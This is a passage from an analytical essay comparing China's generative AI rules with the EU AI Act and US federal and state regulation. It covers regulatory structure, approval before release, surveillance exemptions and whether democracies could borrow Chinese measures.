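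This record partly supports Zhang's argument that the rules do little to protect the public. Most of the duties that help individuals already existed in other laws, and Chambers' *A Quick Glance at China’s First Regulatory Endeavour on Generative AI* found few substantial new obligations. But the campaign against undressing apps does protect people, even if its legal basis comes partly from other rules. Zhang's larger worry is that lenient treatment of AI companies will let regulation fall behind the technology until there is a serious accident. Counts of filings and deleted posts can't show whether this will happen, because they measure how many services the CAC has processed, not how safe those services are.

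## Comparison with Western regulation

In their November 2023 article, Yang and Bernot compared China mainly with the European Union and the United States. The EU was preparing one comprehensive law, the AI Act, while China was regulating "specific aspects of AI one after another". President Biden had just issued an executive order that covered equity and civil rights broadly but also focused on particular uses of AI. Yang and Bernot also counted Britain among the leaders, but didn't describe its rules. They said in passing that Australia was "lagging behind" and still investigating whether to regulate.

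At the time, China was the only one of these jurisdictions with binding rules specifically for generative AI. In *What To Know About China's New AI Regulations* (April 2023), the lawyers Schildkraut and Zhang listed what people in the West were watching instead: the EU's proposal, a White House "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", enforcement by US agencies under existing law, and various state and local laws. Regulation has changed a good deal since then.

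| | Late 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI; general AI law planned | More separate rules, including on labelling and human-like chatbots; no general AI law |
| EU | AI Act still a proposal | AI Act in force, but most duties for high-risk systems delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| United States | Non-binding blueprint; executive order | Order revoked; no general federal law; some state laws, several of them delayed or narrowed |

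Australia still relies on voluntary ethics principles, and White & Case's *AI Watch*, a law firm's tracker, describes further reforms only as a possibility.

### Separate rules or one general law

Lawyers call China's method "vertical" because it has separate rules for each technology or use, while the EU's is "horizontal" because one law, the AI Act, covers AI in general. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes the Act's four levels of risk. The EU bans "unacceptable" uses, such as social scoring, and imposes detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those in critical infrastructure. Chatbots are "limited risk" and mostly face transparency duties, while AI in video games is "minimal risk".

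Vertical rules can be much quicker to make. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, so EU lawmakers had to fit generative AI into a text written before its release. Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, wrote in *What can the EU learn from China's generative AI regulation* that lawmakers had ignored the technology's risks or dealt with them only superficially until they voted on a new version in May 2023. China turned its draft into final rules in three months, which supports Yang and Bernot's point about flexibility. But the EU can move faster when it only has to amend an existing law. It passed the AI Omnibus, the 2026 amendments that delayed the high-risk rules, in about nine months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

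Yang and Bernot warned that companies might find ways around China's narrow definitions, but they also thought that very broad definitions of AI could put systems with different risks under the same rules. The AI Act's levels of risk are meant to avoid the second problem.

In practice the two methods overlap. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind companies use to build chatbots, and its newest ban covers one type of product, software that makes sexual deepfakes. The Interim Measures apply across industries and call for regulation by category and grade. The China Project interpreted this as China adopting a risk-based framework nationally.

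China has nevertheless kept to separate rules. Its labelling measures, in effect since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Rules on human-like chatbots followed in April 2026. These chatbots include AI companions, which Roeingh's essay for the European Chinese Law Research Hub describes as made for personalised, emotionally intense interaction. The draft rules covered AI products that engage people emotionally and brought back the "core socialist values", as Gizmodo's *Draft Chinese AI Rules Outline 'Core Socialist Values'* reported.

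A general AI law looks less likely than it did in 2023. The government's legislative plan of May 2025 called only for "legislative efforts for the healthy development of AI", and many observers concluded that China had paused the project, according to *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025). Chee's *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (September 2026) still described the Chinese system as multiple regulations under the CAC. So far, this matches Yang and Bernot's expectation that China's full framework would consist of its existing policies "and others yet to come".

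### What triggers a duty

Take two products: a chatbot that discusses politics with the public, and a tool that an employer uses internally to rank job applicants.

China scrutinizes the chatbot far more closely, requiring a security assessment and an algorithm filing because the chatbot could influence public opinion. The recruitment tool falls outside the Interim Measures because the public cannot use it, although privacy law still applies.

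The EU's priorities are nearly the reverse. The AI Act lists employment as a high-risk use, along with education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. So the provider of the recruitment tool will have to meet the detailed requirements from December 2027. The company behind the chatbot has to tell users they are talking to a machine, and the developer of the underlying model has to document it. Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties concerning "systemic risk".

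In the United States, the rules vary by state. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required risk management programmes and annual impact assessments for tools such as those that rank applicants. It never took effect. A federal court stayed enforcement in April 2026, and the governor signed a narrower replacement in May, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026).

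If the chatbot's developer is one of the largest, it may have duties whether or not the chatbot discusses politics. California, Illinois and New York require top developers to disclose how they test for "catastrophic risks", as *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) reported. New York also requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties in the millions of dollars for repeat violations, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

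### The harms each government has in mind

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) concludes that China classifies risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse, whereas the EU looks at harm to individual rights. This is accurate for the security assessment but too sweeping for the Interim Measures as a whole, which also cover discrimination and personal data. The Star's *AI developers must learn to dance with shackles on* (2023) analysed the April draft more carefully, treating data protection, non-discrimination and the quality of training data as concerns that China shared with other governments. Analysts it cited said Beijing was particularly concerned with content moderation, security assessments and algorithmic transparency. Algorithmic transparency is no longer distinctive, since the EU and several American states now also require developers to disclose information about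 their models.

All three governments have acted against sexual deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate nude images of real people or remove the clothes from photographs, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. China's 2025 enforcement campaign covered similar apps. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. No other federal AI bill had won such overwhelming support in Congress, according to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026). *Bounding the Black Box* reports that the country had no binding federal AI legislation in early 2026, which is true only if one leaves out this act.

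### Whether the rules bind the state

O'Shaughnessy (2023) notes in *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values* that the April draft did not address the government's own use of AI. The Interim Measures do not address it either. A ministry that offered a chatbot to the public might count as a provider, but a police force that analysed camera footage with its own system would not. The surveillance that Bernot studies in her other work is almost entirely outside these rules.

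The AI Act applies to governments as well as companies. Monique Taylor, who lectures in world politics at the University of Helsinki, wrote for the Lowy Institute in 2025 that the EU was the first major political actor to set enforceable limits on biometric surveillance. The Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places in most circumstances. It also bans social scoring, and Yang and Bernot mention the opaque social credit system as a point of disagreement with China.

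European governments have, however, given themselves more time to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in policing, migration and the courts. These were due to start in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027. The Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes.

President Biden's executive order gave American federal agencies instructions on their own use of AI, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. New guidance issued by the White House budget office that April still requires agencies to assess uses that seriously affect people's rights or safety. A president can withdraw this guidance without Congress, so it is a weaker constraint than the AI Act.

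*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) compares the algorithm registers of Britain and China. The British register covers tools that public bodies use, while the Chinese one covers companies' algorithms.

### Approval before release

China requires providers to complete a security assessment and filing before launching a public chatbot, and the authorities can in effect refuse permission. The EU has no equivalent requirement for chatbots. Its AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to complete a "conformity assessment", a check that the system meets the legal requirements, but in most cases they can do it themselves. In 2023, Shrishak objected to this reliance on self-assessment, fearing that the Act would be as poorly enforced as the EU's data protection law.

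American companies need no federal approval to release a model, but that could change. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan reported that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Two days later, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel found lawmakers more willing to regulate but no quick path to a law. According to Cooley's *State AI Laws* (2026), the White House had urged Congress in March to override certain state laws, so the states' rules may not last even if Congress puts little in their place.

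If the Senate draft became law, the US government would have a power over new models similar to the CAC's. The grounds for using it would be very different, since the draft is about safety and the Chinese assessment also covers political content.

### Angela Zhang's ranking

In August 2023 Angela Zhang, then at Hong Kong University, told the news agency AFP that the EU was the most stringent regulator, the United States the most lenient, and China in between, as Teng reported. She was comparing Chinese rules already in force with a European bill that could still change. Others considered China the strictest. Tech Monitor found that China's April draft made developers more responsible for accuracy than proposals in the EU, the United States or Britain did. Shrishak thought China had stringent requirements for generative AI, while the EU's approach only looked tough.

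Zhang's ranking still describes how much the law covers and what companies stand to lose. The AI Act applies to far more kinds of AI than the Interim Measures do, and it allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, while the Interim Measures contain no fine of their own. The United States remains the most lenient at the federal level. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has more than 90 actions, but *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the country has no comprehensive AI statute.

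For a public chatbot, though, China is the strictest of the three. It limits what the product may say about politics and can stop it from launching. An employer with a recruitment tool would therefore rank the three governments differently from a company with a chatbot. The delay to the AI Act has also narrowed the gap between the EU and the other two, at least until December 2027.

### Can democracies borrow from the Chinese rules?

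In a commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy thought parts of the April draft, such as the ban on profiling and the complaints procedure, could protect millions of people if officials enforced them uniformly. Shrishak went further and recommended that the EU adopt bans on training models with copyright-protected material or personal data without consent. The EU's text required developers only to summarize the copyrighted material they had used, which left it to authors to sue.

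These examples are less convincing now. The CAC dropped the ban on profiling and did not specify what counts as copyright infringement in training. Shrishak also overstated the protection of personal data even in the draft, which accepted legal grounds other than consent, much as European law does.

O'Shaughnessy's main argument does not depend on those details. The draft's principles, such as fairness and transparency, closely resembled those in the American blueprint and in international agreements that their supporters present as democratic. O'Shaughnessy concluded that such principles "can just as easily be used to protect authoritarian states", and that institutions determine how they are used. On this view, democracies should let the public see how regulators use their discretion, and should regulate government uses of AI too.

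O'Shaughnessy also took the draft as evidence that China did not believe it had to develop AI without restraint to compete with the United States. This argument looked weaker two months later, when the CAC relaxed many of the requirements, possibly because of that competition. But China kept binding rules, so the argument still counts somewhat against the claim that a country in an AI race cannot regulate without falling behind.

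In a related complaint, Madeline Carr argued in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (September 2026) that American proposals for global AI governance treat China as the last country to join a system that democracies must first build. China already has rules, assessments, filings and technical standards.

Critics reply that the purpose of these rules matters more than their number. An expert told Tech Monitor that the April draft aimed more to ensure state control than to protect users. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* similarly criticises China's international proposals for emphasising sovereignty and state control and offering little on individual rights. It also cites research on companies outside China that used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Some tried to remove the model's bias in favour of the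 Communist Party, not always successfully, and others did not try. So the effects of political control can spread beyond the country that imposed it, although this is evidence about a model and not about whether another country could copy a particular rule.

Some of the rules clearly don't depend on censorship. Labelling is the best example, since the EU now also requires AI-generated content to be marked, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for certain existing systems. A register of algorithms could also work in a democracy, provided that services were not selected for it by their influence on public opinion.

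The critics' strongest case is against requiring approval before release. A government that only wanted to test for dangerous capabilities would still gain the power to keep a chatbot off the market, and it could be tempted to use that power against answers it disliked. Courts, a free press and published reasons for each refusal would make this harder, but the Interim Measures provide for none of them.
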